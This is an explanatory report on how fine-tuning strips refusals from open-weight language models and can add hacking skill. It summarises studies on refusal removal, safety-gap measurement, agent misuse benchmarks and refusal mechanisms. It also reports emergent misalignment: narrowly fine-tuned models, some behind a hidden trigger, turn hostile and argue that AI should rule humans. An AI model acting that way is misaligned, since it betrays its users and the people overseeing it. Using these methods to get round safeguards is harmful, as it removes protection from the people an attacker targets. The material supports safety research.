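# Harmful fine-tuning of open language models for hacking and disinformation

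## What fine-tuning can change in an open model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and change it. People often call these models open source, although most developers don't publish the training data or training code. Before release, developers usually train a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malicious code. Someone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals or make the model better at harmful work. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) use the term malicious fine-tuning for both.

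Harmful fine-tuning matters more as open models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It also links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

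### Knowledge first, manners later

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model predicts text from an enormous collection, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not consistently answer or refuse questions.

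Post-training gives the model those habits. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some and penalises others, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

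OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI pretrained it on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the training run took 2.1 million hours of chip time. Post-training then taught it to reason at length, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the model gets the result of this training in a file small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip.

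Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it with the same mathematical operations the developer used in post-training. Refusal training makes refusals more likely after certain inputs, but it doesn't install a permanent rule, so further training can make them less likely again. A common fine-tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new ones that amount to less than 1% of the total.

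Why should so little training go so far? One answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that later training only brings this knowledge to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea into something measurable. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

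C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

If this length is small, the model already holds most of what the task needs. No one can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs, each of which sets an upper limit on it. They did this for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes of added information, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

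The same experiments also count against a crude reading of the hypothesis. Models fresh from pretraining could reach the best scores, but doing so could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. Critics cited by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Nathan Lambert, had already objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising through extensive fine-tuning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. It is roughly right that models gain knowledge in pretraining and learn to refuse later, but later training also teaches skills, which is why fine-tuning a model to hack is a concern.

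*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a reason why refusals in particular should be fragile. Its theoretical result, which it calls elasticity, is that under further fine-tuning a model tends to keep what it learned from large datasets and lose what it learned from small ones. Refusal training uses far less data than pretraining, so on this account its effects should be lost first. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), draws a more limited conclusion. Researchers have located components tied to refusal in particular model families, and the evidence fits the view that refusals change more readily than knowledge does, but it does not establish that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

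### What publishing the weights takes from the developer

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the protections available to a developer into four groups. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train it to refuse harmful requests, add filters and monitors, or restrict who may use it. Once other people run the model themselves, the developer can no longer enforce the filters, monitors or access rules.

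Developers lose many safeguards when they release a model openly. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and screen requests and answers with separate classifiers. The developer of an open model can publish such classifiers too, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can switch them off. Labels that mark text or images as machine-made matter for countering propaganda, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that users can remove or bypass any labelling built into an open model.

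Developers also lose the ability to correct or recall a model once they release it openly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. When OpenAI released the model, it acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune it and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Hosting sites can still take a model down, which stops many casual users but leaves every existing copy in place.

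Fine-tuning can also override the refusals of closed models, since some companies let customers fine-tune these models through an online service. The company can at least see the customer's account and close it.

After an open model is released, any remaining protection has to be in its weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only protection that still applies. This is slightly too strong, since knowledge that the model never acquired also stays missing until someone supplies it, and they themselves rate filtering training data among the most durable defences.

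They also describe who might tamper with those weights, ranging from ordinary users who change nothing to skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with nearly the resources of the model's developer. Fine-tuning the very largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, so fewer actors can do it. But it only has to be done once, because a capable team can remove a model's refusals and post the result, and ordinary users can then download the "uncensored" copy without any of the team's skill.

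### Willingness, skill and tools

Reports about dangerous open models often conflate three different changes. Refusal removal makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise decline, which requires no new knowledge. Capability training makes it better at a task. Tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, let it act. A model may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write. Another may comply but produce a program that does not work. A third may write working code but, without a terminal, be unable to run it or see the error messages.

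Wallace and colleagues distinguish refusal removal from capability training. The distinction matters because a model's refusals can hide what it knows. For example, gpt-oss as released scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't measure its knowledge. They also note that capability training need not have a harmful purpose. Hacking skills are useful to defenders too, so an attacker may benefit from training that someone else did for ordinary security work. They expected their own extra training to bring targeted improvements but no dramatic shift in general ability, since gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

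A model can also learn to use tools well. Training it to work in a terminal is capability training, whereas merely giving it access to a terminal does not change its weights. A model with both a terminal and software that manages its steps, known as scaffolding, becomes an agent. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many actions with little human help.

How much tools add depends on the task. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's competitive programming rating from 2463 to 2622, but raised its score on a graduate-level science test only from 80.1% to 80.9%. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that scores fell slightly when testers took tools away from agents working on security exercises. The agents mostly found workarounds, though they generated more text and made more errors, and one model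 struggled without its command line.

When a study changes a model and its scaffolding together, it is unclear which one produced a gain. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of hacking ability, addresses this by running models under three separate conditions: with a plain, uniform set of software, with added coaching during the task, and with the vendor's own command-line program. Comparisons between fine-tuned models also need to separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffolding.

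### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate that capability as a product:

effective dangerous capability = test accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless in themselves. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers.

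| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 60% | 5% | 0.03 |
| After refusal removal | 60% | 95% | 0.57 |
| After refusal removal and capability training | 70% | 95% | 0.665 |
| After capability training alone | 70% | 5% | 0.035 |

Suppose a released model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests, 3 of them correctly. After fine-tuning removes its refusals, it answers 95, 57 of them correctly. The safety gap, which is the difference in the share of requests answered correctly, is therefore 0.54. Then raising the model's accuracy from 60% to 70% adds about 0.10 to the gap, while the same improvement with refusals still in place adds almost nothing. On this measure, most of the change comes from removing refusals. The compliance rates in this example are close to those Dombrowski and colleagues found in real models.

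However, the formula assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on the harmless test questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that it overstates the danger if that is false. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still get 0.25. The formula also treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable. That is doubtful for hacking, where an attack often works only if every step does, so a modest gain in skill may let a model complete an attack it would otherwise have failed at the last step. Capability training can therefore matter even if its figure in the table is small.

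### Measuring hacking and propaganda

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make a system do something its owner does not allow. Researchers mostly test exploit skills with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents on Cybench, a set of 39 CTFs from four competitions. Scoring is simple because an agent solves a task by submitting the right string.

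Cyber ranges are harder because an agent must find its way around a simulated network and chain many steps into a complete attack, but they are still simpler than a real company's systems. Wallace and colleagues take a poor result on such tests as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but they do not take a good result as proof that it could.

Influence operations are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape public opinion, for instance through networks of fake accounts. Unlike a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, a persuasive post has no correct answer from which to compute accuracy, so the safety-gap formula does not apply directly. Researchers have to ask whether a model will write the material, whether readers find it convincing, and whether anyone outside the laboratory sees it.

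### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments that modify a model and test it before and after come closest to showing cause and effect. They show what fine-tuning can do for the researchers who tried it, but not how many other people do it. Tests of models as released are cheaper and cover more models. They give a lower bound on what an attacker could get, because a determined attacker would modify the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test of this kind.

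Neither kind shows how much a person gains from the model. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare people working with a model to people working without it. Judging a release also requires comparing the model with the tools people already have. The risk it adds beyond those tools is called marginal risk.

Surveys of hosting sites and criminal markets can count modified models and their downloads, but not the attacks carried out with them. Case reports document real harm, but they probably miss many attacks, because someone has to notice an attack and trace it to a particular model, which is harder when the model ran on the attacker's own computer.

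One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but passing a test shows only that it withstood the attacks someone tried. More generally, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

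## Experiments on removing refusals

In October 2023, three research groups showed that anyone with a model's weights could remove its refusals quickly and cheaply. Each group measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, and measured again. Later researchers used the same design but tested more models and more ways of changing them. They also checked more carefully whether the changed models still performed well.

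### The first experiments

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The training took about an hour on one graphics chip. The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions before training, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The test questions dealt with illegal activity, hate speech and malware, all of which the researchers had kept out of the training examples. The models had therefore become compliant in general, rather than just memorising some answers. The change also carried over into Chinese and French, although all the training was in English.

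One of the eight models was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about 100,000 safety examples. Fine-tuning it on 50 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 93%.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had become worse at ordinary work, and mostly they hadn't. The same Llama 2 model averaged 55.8 on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language before the change and 55.1 after it. Its maths score fell from 43.1 to 40.6, while some of the other models improved a little.

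These were small models, and larger ones might have been harder to change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model of its day, to remove its refusals. They used one graphics chip and spent less than $200, including the cost of making the training data. The model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%) before fine-tuning and 5 (0.6%) after. The changed model's score rose from 62% to 63% on a test of general knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues kept the changed model and the training data private.

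*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and 100 examples raised it to 80%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

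They then fine-tuned the same models on ordinary instructions like those a company might use to build a product. After one such run, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses was 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Refusals weakened most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so requests related to hacking and propaganda were among the least protected.

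Qi and colleagues found that longer training on the harmless data did not keep raising the rate of harmful answers. They thought this was probably because the model was getting worse at answering at all. This suggests some loss of general ability, although grades for harm are a poor measure of it.

### Fewer examples and lower costs

The cost kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Comparing this with Lermen and colleagues' $200 exaggerates the fall a little, because their budget also covered making data. By the paper's estimate, the job took hundreds of hours of chip time in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The changes to the model fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copy without training anything.

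Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that as few as ten harmful examples, mixed with many more harmless ones, could remove refusals almost entirely. They varied the number of harmful examples on two open models of 8 billion parameters, where a training run took about 15 minutes on average. Their most effective method combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. It also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, through those companies' fine-tuning services. Newer models were no more resistant than older ones, and in several cases seemed more vulnerable.

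Murphy and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful prompts with an automatic grader. The grader, a language model, checks whether an answer complies, rates how specific and convincing it is, and combines these into a score from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1. Many of the changed models scored close to 1.

The researchers checked the abilities of four fine-tuned OpenAI models with a test of general knowledge. Three scored about as well as they had before fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. From results like these, the researchers conclude that whoever releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will help with anything. One knowledge test is not enough to show that the twin is just as capable.

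### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The success of an attack depends so much on how well the researchers set up the training that a single success doesn't show which models are easier to change. To address this, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a program to try 40 different set-ups for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering. It covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, as a well-meaning developer might do, six were fine-tuning for harm, and one altered the model's internal state while it ran, without changing the weights.

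Hossain and colleagues considered only those of the 40 versions that had kept their abilities, meaning that their score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by at most 10%. For example, a model that started at 59% could drop to about 53%. From these, they reported the version with the highest StrongREJECT score.

All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 within that limit under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The five variants that other researchers had hardened against attack did little better. Harmless fine-tuning also had an effect, but a weaker one. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it produced an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious kinds.

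The limit on lost ability mattered a great deal. When the researchers dropped it and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will agree to almost any request but be of little use. Refusal rates alone, which are all some studies report, don't distinguish it from a model that is still capable enough to be dangerous.

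Hossain and colleagues checked whether MMLU-Pro, a limited measure of ability on its own, tracked other tests. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and coding each also fell by 10% or more in 79% to 89% of cases. This gives more confidence about the models they excluded than about the ones they kept, since a model could keep its general knowledge and still lose some skill at writing code.

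In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models usually ended up less harmful after tampering than their base models. In the Llama 3 family they usually ended up more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had little refusal behavior to remove.

All 21 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, about a fifteenth of the size of gpt-oss-120b. The word "leading" is therefore a bit generous in the title of the University of Waterloo's August 2026 press release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials on two bigger models. With one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Size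 gave no protection in these two cases, but two models and one or two kinds of tampering are limited evidence.

### The gap grows with size

If refusals can be removed from models of every size, the danger of a model without them depends on how much it knows. Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit research group FAR.AI measured this danger by multiplying accuracy by compliance, the product that defines the safety gap. They tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The questions covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity part included 516 openly harmful requests.

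The table gives the cybersecurity results for Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The safety gap is this report's own calculation from the published accuracy and compliance. Answer quality is a separate measure, for which another language model graded the models' free-form answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance | Safety gap | Answer quality |
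|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36% → 35% | 3% → 60% | 0.20 | 80% → 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% → 39% | 3% → 50% | 0.18 | 89% → 74% |
| 8 billion | 46% → 44% | 1% → 80% | 0.35 | 93% → 70% |
| 70 billion | 57% → 56% | 12% → 82% | 0.39 | 97% → 84% |
| 405 billion | 62% → 62% | 5% → 87% | 0.51 | 97% → 92% |

The gap more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models store more knowledge, and before fine-tuning their refusals block access to most of it. Most of the 1-billion-parameter model's gap comes from chance, since its accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

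The pattern is less consistent for Qwen 2.5. The smallest model complied with 73% of the harmful cybersecurity requests as released, which left few refusals to remove. By the same calculation, the gap is 0.46 at 32 billion parameters and 0.45 at 72 billion, so it stops growing. Once a model complies with nearly every request, the gap can widen only if the model has more knowledge, and those two Qwen models have about the same amount. Dombrowski and colleagues say that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

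These models' accuracy on the multiple-choice test hardly changed, but the quality of their written answers fell at every size, by 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 5 for the largest model. The multiple-choice test only checks which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, so it can detect knowledge that the model no longer expresses well in writing.

Refusals can be removed with little loss of quality. Dombrowski and colleagues also used a method that edits the weights without further training. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with the cybersecurity requests to 98%, while answer quality fell only from 93% to 92%. The loss of quality in the table therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning.

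They also found a large accidental effect. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, yet its compliance with harmful cybersecurity requests rose from 1% to 84%. Qi and colleagues had seen only 16% in Llama 2 after harmless training. Part of the difference may be due to scoring, because Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest grade for harm.

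For the Llama models as released, the product of accuracy and compliance stayed low at every size. Anyone who judged the release by testing only those versions would have missed that the larger models could do more once their refusals were removed.

### What a compliant answer is worth

None of these experiments tested whether the harmful answers work. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check whether they are correct or complete. An explanation of how to break into a server could score close to 1 even if its commands fail. Yang and colleagues' human raters, who also judged only the text, rated 76% of one changed model's answers as extremely harmful.

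A model's ability on harmful tasks is hard to measure directly, because researchers can't try out attacks on real targets and a public set of dangerous questions with expert answers would serve as a manual for attackers. The "evil twin" claim and the safety-gap formula therefore both have to assume that a model is as able on harmful tasks as on harmless ones.

The University of Waterloo release warns of mass disinformation campaigns and sophisticated email scams. The experiments make it very likely that a model with its refusals removed would write the material for either, but they did not measure whether the material would fool anyone.

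The evidence supports assuming that an open model's refusals will have been removed by the time someone tries to misuse it. Defenders should therefore estimate the risk from what the model can do.

### From answering to acting

Most of these tests grade a model's reply to a single question, but an agent may take a dozen actions before anything looks like a harmful answer. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that learned to refuse in conversation also refuse when acting as agents. It has 110 openly malicious tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the wording and the amount of help. The tasks fall into 11 categories, including cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and hate. To finish a task, an agent has to use between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order, and carry information from one step to the next.

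Scoring mostly relies on fixed rules that check whether the agent took particular actions, such as sending a message to the right address. An agent gets partial credit for finishing part of a task. Each harmful task also has a harmless version on the same subject, which shows how well the agent does when it has no reason to refuse.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that many leading models, acting as agents, carried out a large number of malicious tasks without any jailbreak. When the researchers added a simple jailbreak originally used on chatbots, scores on the tasks rose sharply, and the agents still worked through the steps coherently. The researchers suggest that safety training may not fully transfer from conversation to action. If so, an attacker may sometimes not need to remove an agent's refusals.

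The tools in AgentHarm are simulated, and the tasks are easier than real ones. If an agent sends a fake email through a fake mail program, that shows it is willing and fairly organised, but is little evidence that it could run a fraud. These experiments also did not change any weights. A year later, Murphy and colleagues had tested only questions and answers, and they listed agents among the settings that still needed study. Fine-tuning that removes refusals in conversation would probably remove them in agents too, because refusals there were already weak, but that is an inference from separate experiments.

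### Why refusals come off so easily

One hypothesis is that refusal training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer. Xiangyu Qi, a lead author of the 2023 experiments on harmless training, developed this idea with another group, and they call it shallow safety alignment (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

The researchers first tested models that had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a stock refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who start with an apology and a refusal rarely go on to give instructions. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making it open with the right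 words.

To see whether developers' training does this in practice, they compared chat models with their base models, one word at a time. Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer y. At position k, both models have seen the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token v. The difference between their predictions is

D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v) · log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

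This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models' predictions agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose a response can open only with a refusal or a helpful phrase. If the chat model gives these probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, D_k is about 2.2. If both models then assign the same probabilities to the next word, it drops to 0. In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues examined, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models often continued it.

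The same idea explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Training on a harmful answer reduces the sum of −log p(y_k) over all its tokens, so the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities contribute most. In the invented example above, the helpful opening has a probability of 0.01 and contributes 4.6, while a later word with a probability of 0.9 contributes only 0.1. Training therefore acts most strongly on the opening, where the refusal was. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

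They also suggest why refusal training ends up this way. People who write example answers for training don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is seldom penalised for continuing one.

The hypothesis fits the data well but can't fully explain how refusals work. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe words at each position in an answer. Between positions 20 and 100, a standard method still had an average effect of 3.3 on the paper's scale, and an alternative method reached 9.0. How deep refusals go therefore depends on the training. Qi and colleagues' models also began their answers immediately, whereas gpt-oss and other recent models reason at length first. It is an open question whether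 the first few words matter as much in these newer models.

A second hypothesis concerns the model's internal representations. A language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, and each list can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. When the researchers suppressed that direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened and could both reduce and induce refusals. The finding also helps to explain how Dombrowski and colleagues could remove refusals without any training and with so little damage.

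*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds that they correspond to different directions. These directions still share a common core, and pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A model whose refusals have been suppressed may therefore still detect that a request is harmful, even though it no longer refuses.

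The third and simplest hypothesis is that refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The table above is fairly direct evidence for this, since accuracy on cybersecurity questions barely changed when compliance rose from a few per cent to more than 80%. Fifty-one examples are also far too few to teach a model much about computer security. Yang and colleagues' models answered questions about malware after fine-tuning that never mentioned it, so they must have learned the content earlier.

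These three explanations can all be true. A refusal could depend on a few internal directions, act mostly at the start of an answer, and leave the model's knowledge intact. If so, more refusal training of the same kind won't help much, and a lasting safeguard would have to change more of the model or keep it from learning the harmful knowledge.

### When narrow training changes the whole model

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people. Yet when the researchers asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes recommended dangerous acts or argued that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave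 hostile answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original never did.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code has a different effect from removing its refusals. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models became hostile but still refused harmful requests far more often than a model they had fine-tuned to comply with such requests. The hostility did not appear when users in the training data asked for the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't be the cause. The hostility seems to depend on the model learning to deceive the person it is helping.

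Testers can also miss the effect. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, and it was hostile only after the trigger too, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen normal behavior. Murphy and colleagues point out that the hostility was much stronger when it did appear.

A model that acts against its own user is defective as a hacking tool. This behavior is a greater problem for everyone else who fine-tunes open models, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of coding examples, even one that looks innocent, could change how a model behaves on subjects that nobody thought to test.

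## Experiments on training models to be better at hacking

Removing a model's refusals lets an attacker use whatever skill the model already has. Further training might add to that skill, but only a few public experiments have tested how much. The most ambitious is a study of gpt-oss-120b that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published in August 2025.

Developers of open models had mostly estimated the danger of a release from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. They kept the trained models private and described their method only in outline.

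### A well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, specialised training tasks and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. Such an attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can give an existing one a lot of extra training. The researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so few real attackers would have better tools.

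Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether the trained model would reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model counts as High if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. They expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to carry out more attacks, so a model that only helps someone write code would not qualify.

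An extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the model kept its score on a graduate-level science test.

For the hacking version, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) of high-school, university or unrated difficulty. The tasks covered cryptography, web application flaws and several other fields. The model worked in a terminal and could search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept a set of professional-level CTFs out of training so that the final test would measure skill rather than memory.

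Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. They didn't give these tests to people for comparison, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs.

The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be well below its High level for hacking. The model refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests, so refusals hardly affected its score.

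### Little gain from the training

On the professional CTFs, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. In its model card, OpenAI reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. For these scores, a task counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but according to OpenAI's model card, no model solved any scenario even with them. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released version, which may explain the difference.

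A test on which every model scores zero is also a poor way to detect improvement. A trained model that got twice as far into a network as the original would still have scored 0% if it never reached the goal. The results on the ranges therefore show that gpt-oss could not complete these attacks alone, but they don't show whether training improved its skill.

The researchers then tried other ways to raise the CTF scores. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and in a separate experiment they had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

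Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so training it not to refuse could not raise its scores. Web access hardly helped either, because even after training, the model did not try to search on 74% of occasions, and searching gave it useful information only 4% of the time.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were in general agent skill, meaning the ability to carry out a long task with tools, and had little to do with computer security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, gave up on promising approaches and guessed answers too early. Since gpt-oss had already been trained at length in this skill, they were not surprised that a few hundred security exercises added little.

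This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from reading failed attempts. A direct test would be to improve a model's general skill as an agent without teaching it security, then measure its hacking ability again. If the diagnosis is right, ordinary progress in AI agents could make open models better at hacking even if nobody trains them for it.

### Why biology gained more

Training raised gpt-oss's scores much more in biology than in hacking. On the long-form biology questions that the released model had refused to answer, the trained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web access, two changes that had barely improved the model's hacking scores.

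Much of the gain in biology therefore reflects the safety gap. The training added some ability, but the model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after the researchers trained it on that kind of problem.

The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with web access. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so these comparisons understate what an attacker could get from those models. Wallace and colleagues conclude in the ICLR 2026 conference version of the paper that releasing gpt-oss added only limited new harm.

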